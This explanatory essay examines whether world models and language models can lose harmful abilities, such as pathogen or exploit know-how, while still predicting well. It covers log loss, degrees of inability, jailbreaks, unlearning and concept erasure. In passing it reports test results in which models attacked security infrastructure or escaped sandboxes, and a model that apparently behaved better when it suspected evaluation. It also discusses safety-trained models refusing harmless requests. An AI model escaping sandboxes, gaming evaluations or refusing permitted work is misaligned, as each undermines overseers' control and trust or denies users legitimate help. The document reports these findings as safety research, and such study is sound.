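# Can a world model be made incapable of harmful outputs and still model the world well?

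## What a world model is and what is being asked of it

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation continues, given the observations so far and, in some models, an action. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and can use them to try out an action before taking it. Engineers now use world models to let robots rehearse a movement, to generate video that a viewer can steer, and to produce rare traffic situations for self-driving cars. In a broad sense, the term also covers the language models behind chatbots. Researchers in different fields use the term for quite different systems, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that there is no agreed definition.

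A model that predicts the world well will predict some bad things, because traffic includes collisions, chemistry includes poisons, and any large collection of human writing includes abuse and fraud. The question is whether developers can make a world model incapable of producing harmful outputs without making it worse at predicting everything else.

### Models of states and models of text

A dynamics model estimates the next state of some system from its present state and an action. For a car at a junction, the state might consist of the position and speed of every vehicle nearby, and the action might be "brake". A real car never has the full state, only what its cameras and other sensors pick up. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, therefore writes the model as a probability over observations:

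p(o<sub>t+1</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

Here o<sub>t+1</sub> is the next observation, a<sub>t</sub> is the current action, and h<sub>t</sub> is the history of earlier observations and actions. Feeding each prediction back into the model runs it forward many steps, so a planner can compare the futures that follow from different actions. An agent can also train inside the model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside an environment that their model simulated.

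Without the current action, the same formula describes plain video prediction. Footage is far more plentiful than recordings with action labels, but Zhu points out that a model trained on footage alone averages over whatever the people in it tended to do, which limits its use for choosing actions. Genie 3, an interactive model from Google DeepMind, does use actions. It generates 24 frames a second, computing each from the earlier frames and the user's latest input, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025).

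Other designs predict a compressed summary of the next observation instead of its pixels. A network that gives every scene the same summary will predict the next summary perfectly, but its summaries will carry no information. A low prediction error therefore means little unless the summaries contain enough information about the scene.

The harm an output can do also depends on where it goes. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, distinguishes models inside a planning loop, where a wrong prediction leads to a wrong movement, from video generators whose output goes to a person or another program. A depicted crash is harmless in a planning loop if it makes the planner brake, while the effect of a crash in a generated video depends on who wanted the footage.

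A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each next token given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole document. To write, the model draws a token from these estimated probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

Calling this a world model takes some argument. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) treats it as a special case in which the state is the text so far and the only action is to append a token. That fits the formula, but the "world" being modeled is then only text. Zhu gives the stronger reason that text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so a network that predicts text well may learn a good deal about what the text describes. A model that gives "shattered" a high probability after "she dropped the glass on the stone floor and it" has learned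 something about glass, or at least about how people write about glass.

Text also records what people do. Zhu shows that when a transcript alternates between what an agent observes and what it does next, training on next tokens teaches a single network both a model of how the environment responds and a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action. A language model that can predict the next line of a swindler's letter can therefore write that line, with nothing added. With a pure dynamics model, predicting a theft is further from committing one, because something else has to choose the actions.

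### How a model learns to predict

Most world models are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Large models have billions of them. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. These intermediate numbers are the network's internal representations, and researchers study them to find out what information the network has extracted from its input. The parameters start out random. The training program measures the error in the network's predictions and computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. It then uses the gradient to adjust the parameters so that the error shrinks, and repeats the procedure an enormous number of times.

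Some large models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", so each token uses only a fraction of the parameters. Ordinary training doesn't assign the experts subjects such as chemistry or law, and any specialisation that arises is a by-product.

The usual measure of error is log loss. It depends only on the probability p that the model gave to the outcome that in fact occurred:

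loss = −log<sub>2</sub> p

The log loss is 1 bit for an outcome to which the model gave probability 0.5, about 6.6 bits for one it gave 0.01, and close to zero for one it gave 0.99. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) explains that a file compressor built on the model would need about that many bits to store the outcome, so predicting well is equivalent to compressing well.

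If one van in a hundred runs the red light in a set of traffic recordings, a model that gives this event its true probability, 0.01, has an average loss of about 0.08 bits per van. A model that understates the probability as 0.001 has an average loss of about 0.10 bits, because the loss on each violation is nearly 10 bits. A model that overstates it as 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.18 bits, because the loss on every van that obeys the light is slightly higher. The true probability gives the lowest loss, and all of these figures would be the same for an equally rare but harmless event, such as a van waiting at a green light for a duck to cross.

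Log loss has no term for harm. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) states the general result for text, which is that minimising the expected loss amounts to minimising the divergence between the distribution of the data and that of the model. If insults appear at a certain rate in some context, the best-scoring model gives them the same rate there. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of how far models repeat common human falsehoods, similarly notes that an offensive statement may well be more probable, given the training text, than an inoffensive alternative. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, private details about individuals and faulty code among the things the standard objective teaches a model to imitate.

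Users often need a world model to predict harm accurately. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes a driving model that learns to associate poor visibility with a higher risk of collision, an association nobody would want to remove. Zou's own point, however, is that accurate prediction alone does not justify confidence that a system is safe, because that confidence also requires knowing what would happen if conditions changed.

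Pretraining is training on a very large body of general data, and it supplies most of a language model's knowledge. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model a usable product, such as teaching it to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it in post-training, and anyone else who has the model's parameters can use it for their own purposes.

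These later stages can change what a model tends to say without erasing what it learned earlier. Korbak and colleagues cite several studies in which large language models resisted forgetting their training data, with larger models resisting more. A model that declines to explain something may therefore still contain the explanation.

### The dispute over the name

Several researchers object to calling language models world models. Yann LeCun, who leads a company that builds another type of world model, said in October 2026 that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions, as The Korea Times reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). Gary Marcus, quoted in *AI and World Models* (2026), wants the term to mean persistent, stable and updatable representations of particular things, closer to a physics engine.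 *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of that field, uses a different criterion. It requires predicted futures to follow from the robot's actions, so a video generator does not qualify merely because its output looks plausible.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from experiments with the board game Othello. Melanie Mitchell (2025) describes them in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million sequences of legal moves, with no information about a board or its rules, until it almost always produced a legal next move. They then trained probes, separate small classifiers that estimate what stands on each square from the network's internal representations. The probes were right about 98 per cent of the time. Mitchell was unimpressed at first, because these probes were complex enough to have computed the board state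 themselves. Neel Nanda and collaborators removed most of that doubt. They relabelled the squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and much simpler probes then reached 99.5 per cent. When they altered the encoded board inside the network, its predicted moves changed accordingly.

So the network did represent the board, but a group of student researchers who looked further found that it did so through a large collection of local rules, each tied to a few squares. Some of the rules contradicted others, though together they nearly always gave the right position. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result in physics. The researchers trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could predict the orbits of planets in new systems, then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet.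 A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed little further training, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best fitted its answers did not resemble Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems.

Both experiments used networks much narrower than a commercial language model, so they cannot establish what large models contain. They do show that models can predict accurately with quite different kinds of internal knowledge. The kind of knowledge matters for removing harm. If a model derived medicines and poisons from one compact account of chemistry, it would be hard to remove only the knowledge of poisons, but if it relied on thousands of local rules, some of them could perhaps be removed without the others. The dispute over the term "world model" doesn't affect this, so the broad definition is sufficient here, and the same question applies to a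 language model and a driving simulator.

### The question and three answers

A harmful output may be a depiction of a harmful event, usable hazardous know-how, or harmful conduct such as abuse or deception. "Incapable" may mean anything from trained to refuse to lacking the relevant knowledge. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, argued against trying to prevent harmful outputs by changing the training data. People can read a racist text without adopting its views, and the paper called for models that can likewise understand such material and set it aside. Such a model would behave well but would still be capable of harmful outputs.

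The harmful part may be separable from the rest. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are a small part of human writing, and a model without them might still predict the weather, the next scene of a novel and most of biology. Developers could then leave the material out of training, or confine it to parameters that they can delete, with little effect on performance elsewhere. The harmful ability would also have to remain absent when a tester trained the model further and measured again.

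The opposing view is that harmful and useful capabilities cannot be separated because they depend on the same knowledge. A model that can predict when a car will stop in time can also predict when it will not. On this view, removing any of that knowledge either damages something useful or leaves enough for the model to work out what is missing.

The answer may depend on what developers try to remove, because a laboratory protocol, the course of a road accident and the ability to deceive are connected to the rest of the world to very different degrees.

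Average log loss is too coarse a measure to distinguish between these answers. Suppose that a hazardous subject accounts for one token in 100,000, and that removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5 bits each. The average over all text rises by only 0.00005 bits per token, too little to notice. Equal damage to a neighbouring subject of the same size, such as vaccine design, would be just as hard to notice, so each neighbouring subject has to be tested separately.

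## What counts as a bad output, and what "incapable" can mean

Before testers can measure whether a model has lost a harmful ability, someone has to decide which outputs count as harmful and how completely the ability must be removed. Two people may disagree about whether a harmless world model is possible merely because they use different standards.

### Three kinds of bad output

Some outputs depict harmful events, as when a driving simulator generates five seconds of video in which a lorry hits a cyclist. An engineer training a braking system needs an accurate clip of such a crash. A fraudster could send the same clip to an insurer as proof of an accident that never happened, and a stalker could send it to a cyclist as a threat. Depictions do harm through what viewers believe or feel, and the simulator has no information about the viewers. A few depictions, most clearly sexual images of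 children, are unacceptable whoever asks for them, but a depiction of a crash is not one of these.

Usable hazardous know-how lets someone do serious harm that they could not have done without it. A crime novel may describe a poisoning at length without making any reader more able to poison someone, so it depicts harm but contains no such know-how. A laboratory protocol for growing a virus is harder to classify, because the makers of many vaccines have to grow virus in quantity and so would someone building a biological weapon. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) points out that vaccine development depends on the same virology that can help someone synthesise a pathogen, so developers who want a capable model often have to keep knowledge that carries risk.

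Computer security has the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the European Union's cybersecurity agency used the company's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and how Poland's computer emergency team found six in a widely used router system. The suppliers have since published fixes, but until then an attacker could have used the same ten findings.

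How dangerous know-how is also depends on what the reader already knows. Instructions that would greatly help an amateur might contain nothing new for a professional virologist. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accounts for this with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached only the lower threshold.

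Harmful conduct is something the model itself does to someone, such as abusing or deceiving them. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A chatbot that calls a customer a worthless idiot uses the phrase, while a moderation tool that quotes it to explain why a comment was removed only mentions it. The tool needs to quote the comment, so a model that could not produce the phrase could not write the explanation. Similarly, a false sentence deceives only when somebody is supposed to believe it, so a liar's lines in a play do not deceive the audience.

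With conduct, developers want to prevent an act, but the model may keep the ability to perform it. Recent tests suggest that models can become more capable of an act while attempting it less often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test with very hard hacking tasks, in which models could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests. GPT-6 Astra, which is considerably better at hacking, never tried. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), most of which could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios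 and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, although Anthropic considers the newer model its most capable at cybersecurity engineering.

These results may make the newer models look better than they are. Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models did, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

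### Harm depends on the user and the use

A program given only the video of the crash, the text of the protocol or the words of the insult cannot correctly classify it as harmful or harmless, because the same output can be useful in one setting and harmful in another. The moderator needs the insult and the customer should not receive it, so a program that treats both cases the same way will get one of them wrong.

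A small calculation shows when a ban for everyone makes sense all the same. Let q be the share of requesters who would misuse an output, H the harm from one misuse, and B the benefit from one legitimate use. If nobody can get the output elsewhere, giving it to everyone does more good than harm when

(1 − q)B > qH

If one requester in a thousand would misuse an output, banning it is better only when a single misuse does more than 999 times as much harm as a single legitimate use does good. An insult falls far below that threshold. A method for making a pathogen more lethal could exceed it many times over, because one misuse might kill very many people. So a ban can be right even for an output that is usually harmless, if the worst use is bad enough.

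Information about the requester changes q, and developers already use this information. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk, and to apply stricter limits on some subjects to users under 18. Astra's system card also describes tests about self-harm and violence in which the harmful intention is typically clear only from the whole conversation. A filter that checked each message separately would miss these cases.

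When a developer deletes knowledge from a model's parameters, vaccine researchers lose access to it along with weapon makers. The developer could try to train the model to refuse only the weapon makers, but they might then talk it into giving them instructions, which they cannot do if the instructions have been deleted.

### Four degrees of inability

Someone who calls a model "incapable" of an output may be making any of four claims. Each is stronger than the one before, and each would be refuted by a different test result.

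| Degree | The claim | A result that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The model declines a plain request | It answers a plain request |
| Suppression | No wording of the request obtains the output | A disguised or repeated request obtains it |
| Absence | The model would have to be taught the material at length | Brief further training brings the output back |
| Absence beyond reconstruction | The model cannot work the material out either | It does so from its other knowledge, or from harmless documents |

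Jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a refusal, show the difference between refusal and suppression. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra did not refuse the other 8.5 per cent, so this is not suppression. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but OpenAI uses the same logic in one of its tests, where a model withstands an attacker with n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

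Suppression is enough to stop people who can only send requests to a model on a company's servers, but not people who have the parameters and can fine-tune them. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the usual post-training methods mostly suppress abilities. Unlearning is meant to remove the ability, but they cite several studies in which the supposedly forgotten material came back.

Researchers testing for absence have to define brief training. A capable model learns quickly from good examples even when the subject is new to it, so fast learning alone is weak evidence that the knowledge was already there. A fair test needs a comparison model of similar ability that was never trained on the material. Suppose the comparison model needs 10,000 training examples to reach a certain score. If the treated model needs only 200, most of the knowledge was still in its parameters. If it also needs about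 10,000, the result is consistent with absence.

The highest degree requires more than having no stored instructions, because the model may still be able to derive them. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a model that recovers a dangerous ability by combining harmless facts, some of which the user might supply in the request. A serious test of this degree would therefore give the model reference works and plenty of time to reason.

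Testing can disprove any of these claims but cannot prove them, because a tester who doesn't find an ability may not have tried hard enough. Siddiqui and colleagues call it an open challenge to certify that an ability is absent rather than just unobserved.

The higher degrees also suit some bad outputs better than others. Absence is a sensible aim for weapon instructions but would be a mistake for insults and crashes, because the moderator's tool has to recognize insults and the driving simulator has to predict collisions.

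### Capability control as a separate goal

In *Position*, Siddiqui and colleagues argue for firm limits. They define capability control as setting and enforcing boundaries on a model's behaviour by inhibiting or erasing particular abilities, so that nobody can elicit them in ordinary use or in an attack. They want developers to treat this separately from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Most developers now pursue both in the same post-training.

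The argument is that an aligned model has to judge a request by its context, since a question that suits a toxicology class may be improper elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A limit that applies in every context leaves no exception for them to claim. The paper's example is detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, which a model should never give.

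That example fits the argument unusually well. Few people have a legitimate need for such guidance, and a single misuse could be catastrophic, so the calculation above supports a ban. A protocol for growing a vaccine virus fits less well, and the authors accept that absolute limits are hard to define for this sort of knowledge. A rule against insults or crashes that ignored context would also forbid the moderator's report and the engineer's clip.

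One objection to separate limits is that a perfectly aligned model wouldn't need them, because it would decline harmful requests anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that alignment depends on context, which attackers can manipulate. This is a good reply for existing models, which attackers do manage to fool, but a perfectly aligned model would presumably recognize the manipulation.

The paper divides the methods of control into three groups according to where they act:

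- Data-based control changes what the model learns from. Developers can filter out documents, choose a narrower collection from the start, or train on synthetic text. To remove an ability this way, they have to identify almost every document that contributes to it, and if they miss too many, they have to train the model again.
- Learning-based control changes the parameters or the internal representations. It includes refusal training and unlearning, and it can work when developers have found only some of the relevant examples. Further training can often reverse it.
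- System-based control surrounds the model with other software, such as classifiers that check requests and answers, or rules about which tools the model may use. Such rules can sometimes give a real guarantee. If the surrounding software never grants access to a bank account, the model cannot move money from it, whatever text it produces.

System-based control makes a product incapable of harmful outputs without changing the underlying model. A customer who can reach the model only through the product may not care about the difference, but it matters a great deal for open-weight models. Anyone can download their parameters, and whoever runs the model can leave out the surrounding software. For these models, the authors consider control of the training data the most robust defence.

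Siddiqui and colleagues aim for absolute prohibition but say that current methods often fall short of it, because learned behaviour is probabilistic, useful and dangerous knowledge overlap, and attackers find ways round the safeguards. They therefore recommend combining all three groups of methods, so that one may catch what another misses.

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making an ability harder to elicit is worthwhile even if a determined attacker with unlimited resources could still recover it, since most attackers have limited resources. This is their answer to critics who think harmful and useful knowledge cannot be separated and who might therefore call removal futile. The approach is sensible security policy, but it means no longer claiming that the model is incapable, and it leaves open how much a more thorough removal would damage the model's other abilities.

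They suspect that capability control causes most of the alignment tax, which is the tendency of post-training to worsen a model's performance on some other tasks. Their evidence is that safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests. These refusals are a real problem for users, but a model can refuse a request and still have the knowledge to answer it, so they provide little evidence about whether limits on harmful outputs reduce general modelling ability.

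### Current practice

The leading developers release capable models and restrict what most customers can do with them. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations that it says have "identical model weights". Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations vetted by Anthropic get direct access. Anthropic wanted a wide safety margin for Fable, and acknowledges that its classifiers will therefore continue to block some harmless requests.

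The arrangement goes back to Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. When Fable 5 received a risky request, it passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete such requests. This is a more genuine inability than refusal, but Opus 4.8 has it because it is a weaker model in general, and developers would like to avoid that weakness.

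Anthropic kept the two-version design for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in the autumn. Fable 5.2 still blocks the writing of exploits (working attacks on software flaws) and most biology research tasks. Help Net Security reports that it blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are no weaker. A company can change what a model blocks from one release to the next more easily than it can restore knowledge it has removed from the parameters.

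OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. According to the release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version will review code for security and repair flaws but will refuse more advanced work, such as writing an exploit to demonstrate that a flaw is real. It refuses this work even though the model is clearly capable of it. Without the production safeguards, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during a related evaluation.

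An earlier OpenAI model shows how much can depend on training a model to refuse. In tests with advanced cybersecurity requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent. A version for approved defenders, without the external safeguards, responded to 2 per cent, so removing them made almost no difference. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the company built the Cyber model on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it to refuse less often and to perform better at several specialised tasks. The jump from 2 to 95 per cent doesn't show how much skill Sol already had, because the Cyber model had this extra training and a response rate measures willingness more than skill. Sol's score of 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench, again without production safeguards,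 suggests that it already had plenty of skill.

These restrictions also affect people who defend computer systems. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of approved customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on the version for ordinary defenders put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

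## What it means for harm and competence to be entangled

Developers could delete hazardous knowledge instead of blocking requests for it, but useful knowledge may go with it. How much goes depends on entanglement, the degree to which removing the harmful part of a model necessarily worsens the rest. Researchers use the word for overlap in three places:

- Two tasks may need the same information. A locksmith and a burglar both have to know how a lock works.
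- A network may use similar internal representations for two subjects, even if neither subject has any bearing on the other.
- The same weights may take part in the calculations for both subjects.

Overlap in information comes from the tasks, so no training method can remove it. Overlap in representations and weights depends on how a particular network developed, and may differ between two networks trained on the same data. The claim that harm and competence are inseparable is therefore much stronger when it is about information than when it is about one model's representations and weights.

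### The least that a deletion can cost

Suppose developers want to delete a piece of knowledge H and keep everything else, R. The model also has a harmless task, which is to predict some outcome Y. The best predictor that knows only R has an average log loss equal to the conditional entropy H(Y | R), the number of bits of uncertainty about Y that R leaves open. (The H in front of a bracket is the usual symbol for entropy and has nothing to do with the deleted knowledge H.) A predictor that also knows H can get its loss down to H(Y | R, H). The least possible rise in loss from deleting H is the difference:

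I(Y; H | R) = H(Y | R) − H(Y | R, H)

Information theorists call this quantity conditional mutual information. It is never negative, because a predictor can always ignore H. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) showed that using log loss for this measurement is less arbitrary than it may look. The paper's only requirement is that re-describing an outcome, without losing anything relevant, never increases the measured benefit of extra information. For outcomes with three or more possible values, only conditional mutual information meets this requirement, apart from the choice of units. For yes-or-no outcomes, other measures also meet it, but the formula for log loss still holds.

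For example, let H be the result of a fair coin toss, let Y equal H with probability 0.9, and let R be independent of both. Without H, the best prediction for Y is fifty-fifty, with a loss of 1 bit. With H, the predictor gives probability 0.9 to the outcome that matches the coin. Its loss is 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 3.32 bits one time in ten, which averages 0.47 bits. Deleting H therefore raises the average loss by at least 0.53 bits per prediction, whatever the design of the network.

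The formula assumes that the model made the best possible use of H before the deletion. If the model had used H badly, deleting it would worsen the model's predictions less. Nobody has a figure like 0.53 for real virology. Mutual information is hard to estimate from a limited number of samples, so the formula is mainly useful for working out when a deletion could leave the model's predictions no worse.

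Removing harmful information from a model doesn't make a prediction less accurate if that information adds nothing useful to what the model retains. For example, the password to a stranger's email account doesn't help forecast the weather, so a model can lose the password and forecast as well as before.

Deleting H also leaves predictions of Y intact if R already contains all the information H carries about Y, but this can easily mislead a developer about whether the deletion made the model safer. Suppose a model learned a bomb-making manual in English and again in a Spanish translation. Deleting the English version doesn't remove any knowledge, because the model still has the Spanish one. In other cases R contains only the harmless part of H. A doctor has to know that a substance is poisonous and how to treat a patient who has swallowed it, but not how to manufacture it. If the model keeps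 the medical facts, deleting the recipe doesn't affect the doctor and may still stop a poisoner. Predictions of Y are unchanged in both cases, so developers also have to test how well the remaining knowledge predicts H, which is the problem of reconstruction.

Knowledge can also look irrelevant by itself and still be essential. Let H and R be two separate coin tosses, and let Y be whether they match. Neither toss alone helps predict Y, but the two together determine it, so deleting H loses a full bit of information about Y. A tester who checked only whether H by itself predicted Y would have expected the deletion to lose nothing.

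The same dependence appears in an experiment with a trained eraser. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes data with one useful variable whose dependence on an unwanted concept could be adjusted, and other useful variables that were independent of it. The eraser kept detection of the concept at chance level throughout. The independent variables stayed almost perfectly recoverable, while the dependent one became gradually harder to recover as its dependence on the concept grew. This gradual decline suggests that when a hazardous subject is weakly connected to a useful one, removing the hazardous subject need not do much damage to the useful one.

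### Features as directions

Even two subjects that share no information may interfere with each other inside a network. A layer represents its input as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which describes an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French", as directions in this space. When a feature is present, the network adds an arrow in its direction.

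A layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 features whose directions are all at right angles to each other. Networks can hold more features by using directions that are not exactly at right angles, which is called superposition. For example, three features can fit in a two-dimensional plane by pointing to the corners of a triangle. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons in very small networks, but cautions that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real ones.

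Superposition works because most features are rare. Few texts discuss medieval law, beekeeping and diesel engines together, so the features for these subjects can share dimensions and rarely interfere with one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones are easier to pack together. If large models follow this pattern, the features for hazardous subjects are likely to share dimensions with other features, because those subjects are rare in ordinary text.

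Changing one feature disturbs the others that share its dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related in the data. A bigger network might reduce incidental interference because it has more dimensions. It would presumably do less to separate growing a virus for a vaccine from growing it for a weapon, because these share dimensions as a result of being related.

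The damage done by removing a harmful direction depends on the angle between it and the useful direction. Let both directions have length 1, and let c be the cosine of that angle. The part of the useful direction that lies along the harmful one has length |c|. If an editor removes everything along the harmful direction, what is left of the useful direction has squared length 1 − c², by Pythagoras' theorem.

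| Cosine | Angle | Squared length that the useful direction keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 84° | 99% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 75% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% |

Two directions chosen at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so removing one leaves more than 99.9 per cent of the other. If a network represents subjects as directions like these, a careful edit should spare unrelated subjects and do most of its damage to those represented similarly to the harmful one.

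The loss of squared length can differ from the loss of accuracy, because later layers may still detect an arrow that has shrunk to a fifth of its squared length, or may fail to pick out a slightly shortened one from other signals. Removing a direction can also damage others at right angles to it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two perpendicular directions that both contributed to refusals. Removing one weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix directions. A cosine measured at one layer can therefore understate the damage.

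### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure uses this geometry to edit a model's representations so that nobody can tell from them whether a chosen concept applies, with as little other change as possible. Much of the work concerns gender or religion, which companies may want to hide from software that screens job applicants, but the same mathematics applies to a hazardous subject.

*LEACE* (2023) proves exactly when erasure succeeds against linear classifiers, which decide from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. For representations of men's and women's biographies, no linear classifier can predict gender with a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, both groups have the same average representation. The paper also derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. For a concept with two values, this edit removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing*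 (2026) points out. The guarantee covers only average loss, so a linear score may still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

How much such an edit damages a model's other abilities varies greatly with the concept. When the *LEACE* researchers erased gender from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, a classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, so the edit removed something the classifier had relied on. But when the researchers trained a new classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

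They then erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several larger models. The loss of Meta's LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. The loss of Pythia-12B, from the research group EleutherAI, rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone. When the researchers removed the same number of random directions as a control, LLaMA-7B's loss stayed at 0.69.

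The random control is the most informative comparison, because the edits were equally large and only one did serious damage. Gender and part of speech are harder to compare, since the gender edit affected a single layer. The difference between them still makes sense, because a model needs the part of speech to predict nearly every word but can usually work out a profession without knowing the person's gender. In how much a model needs it for prediction, detailed knowledge of a pathogen is probably more like gender for most text, and more like part of speech for text on neighbouring parts of virology. *LEACE* doesn't test this, and suggests studying concepts much narrower than part of speech in further work.

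Linear erasure also protects only against linear classifiers. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so they might still recover the erased concept. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, built an eraser meant to withstand nonlinear classifiers and tracked how much useful information it lost as erasure proceeded. It preserved more when they applied it to more capable models, whose representations kept different properties more separate. If that holds for hazardous subjects too, removing them could do less damage to other knowledge as models improve, though the study concerned social and demographic attributes.

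How much could an ideal eraser keep? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit. Let X be the original representation, A the concept and Z the edited representation. Perfect erasure means that Z carries no information about A, or I(Z; A) = 0. The paper proves that Z can then carry at most this much information about X:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

For example, a vocabulary might have four equally common words, two in group A and two in group B. Identifying a word takes 2 bits, one of which identifies its group. An eraser can give the first word of each group one code and the second word of each group another. Someone who sees the code can tell whether the word was first or second, which is 1 bit, but learns nothing about its group. This eraser reaches the limit because it removes only the information about the group.

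Erasure can remove only the concept here because the two groups have the same pattern of word frequencies. If one group had a common word and a rare word while the other had two equally common ones, perfect erasure would still be possible but would remove other information too. In tests on artificial data, the paper's own method reached the limit when the patterns matched and fell short when they did not. The linear methods preserved more information but leaked the concept. Earlier nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost a good deal of other information.

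The proof assumes a finite set of representations, each belonging to only one group. It also counts bits without regard to their use. Losing one bit of a representation is trivial if no retained task uses it, but very damaging to performance if every prediction depends on it, as with parts of speech. Developers therefore need both this general limit and the earlier formula, with its specific task Y, to find out whether harm and competence are entangled.

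### Overlap in weights

An eraser of this kind edits representations while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can skip the edit. Developers who want a lasting removal would rather change the weights themselves, but the same weights may serve both harmful and useful purposes.

A small change to the weights leaves the loss on a useful task roughly the same if the change is at right angles to the gradient of that loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) bases a training method on this. The method computes gradients on a few small datasets for abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and restricts safety training to directions at right angles to all of them. It recomputes the gradients periodically because they shift as the weights change. The method can protect only the abilities that the datasets represent, so if none of them covers vaccine design, safety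 training could still damage the model's ability to do it.

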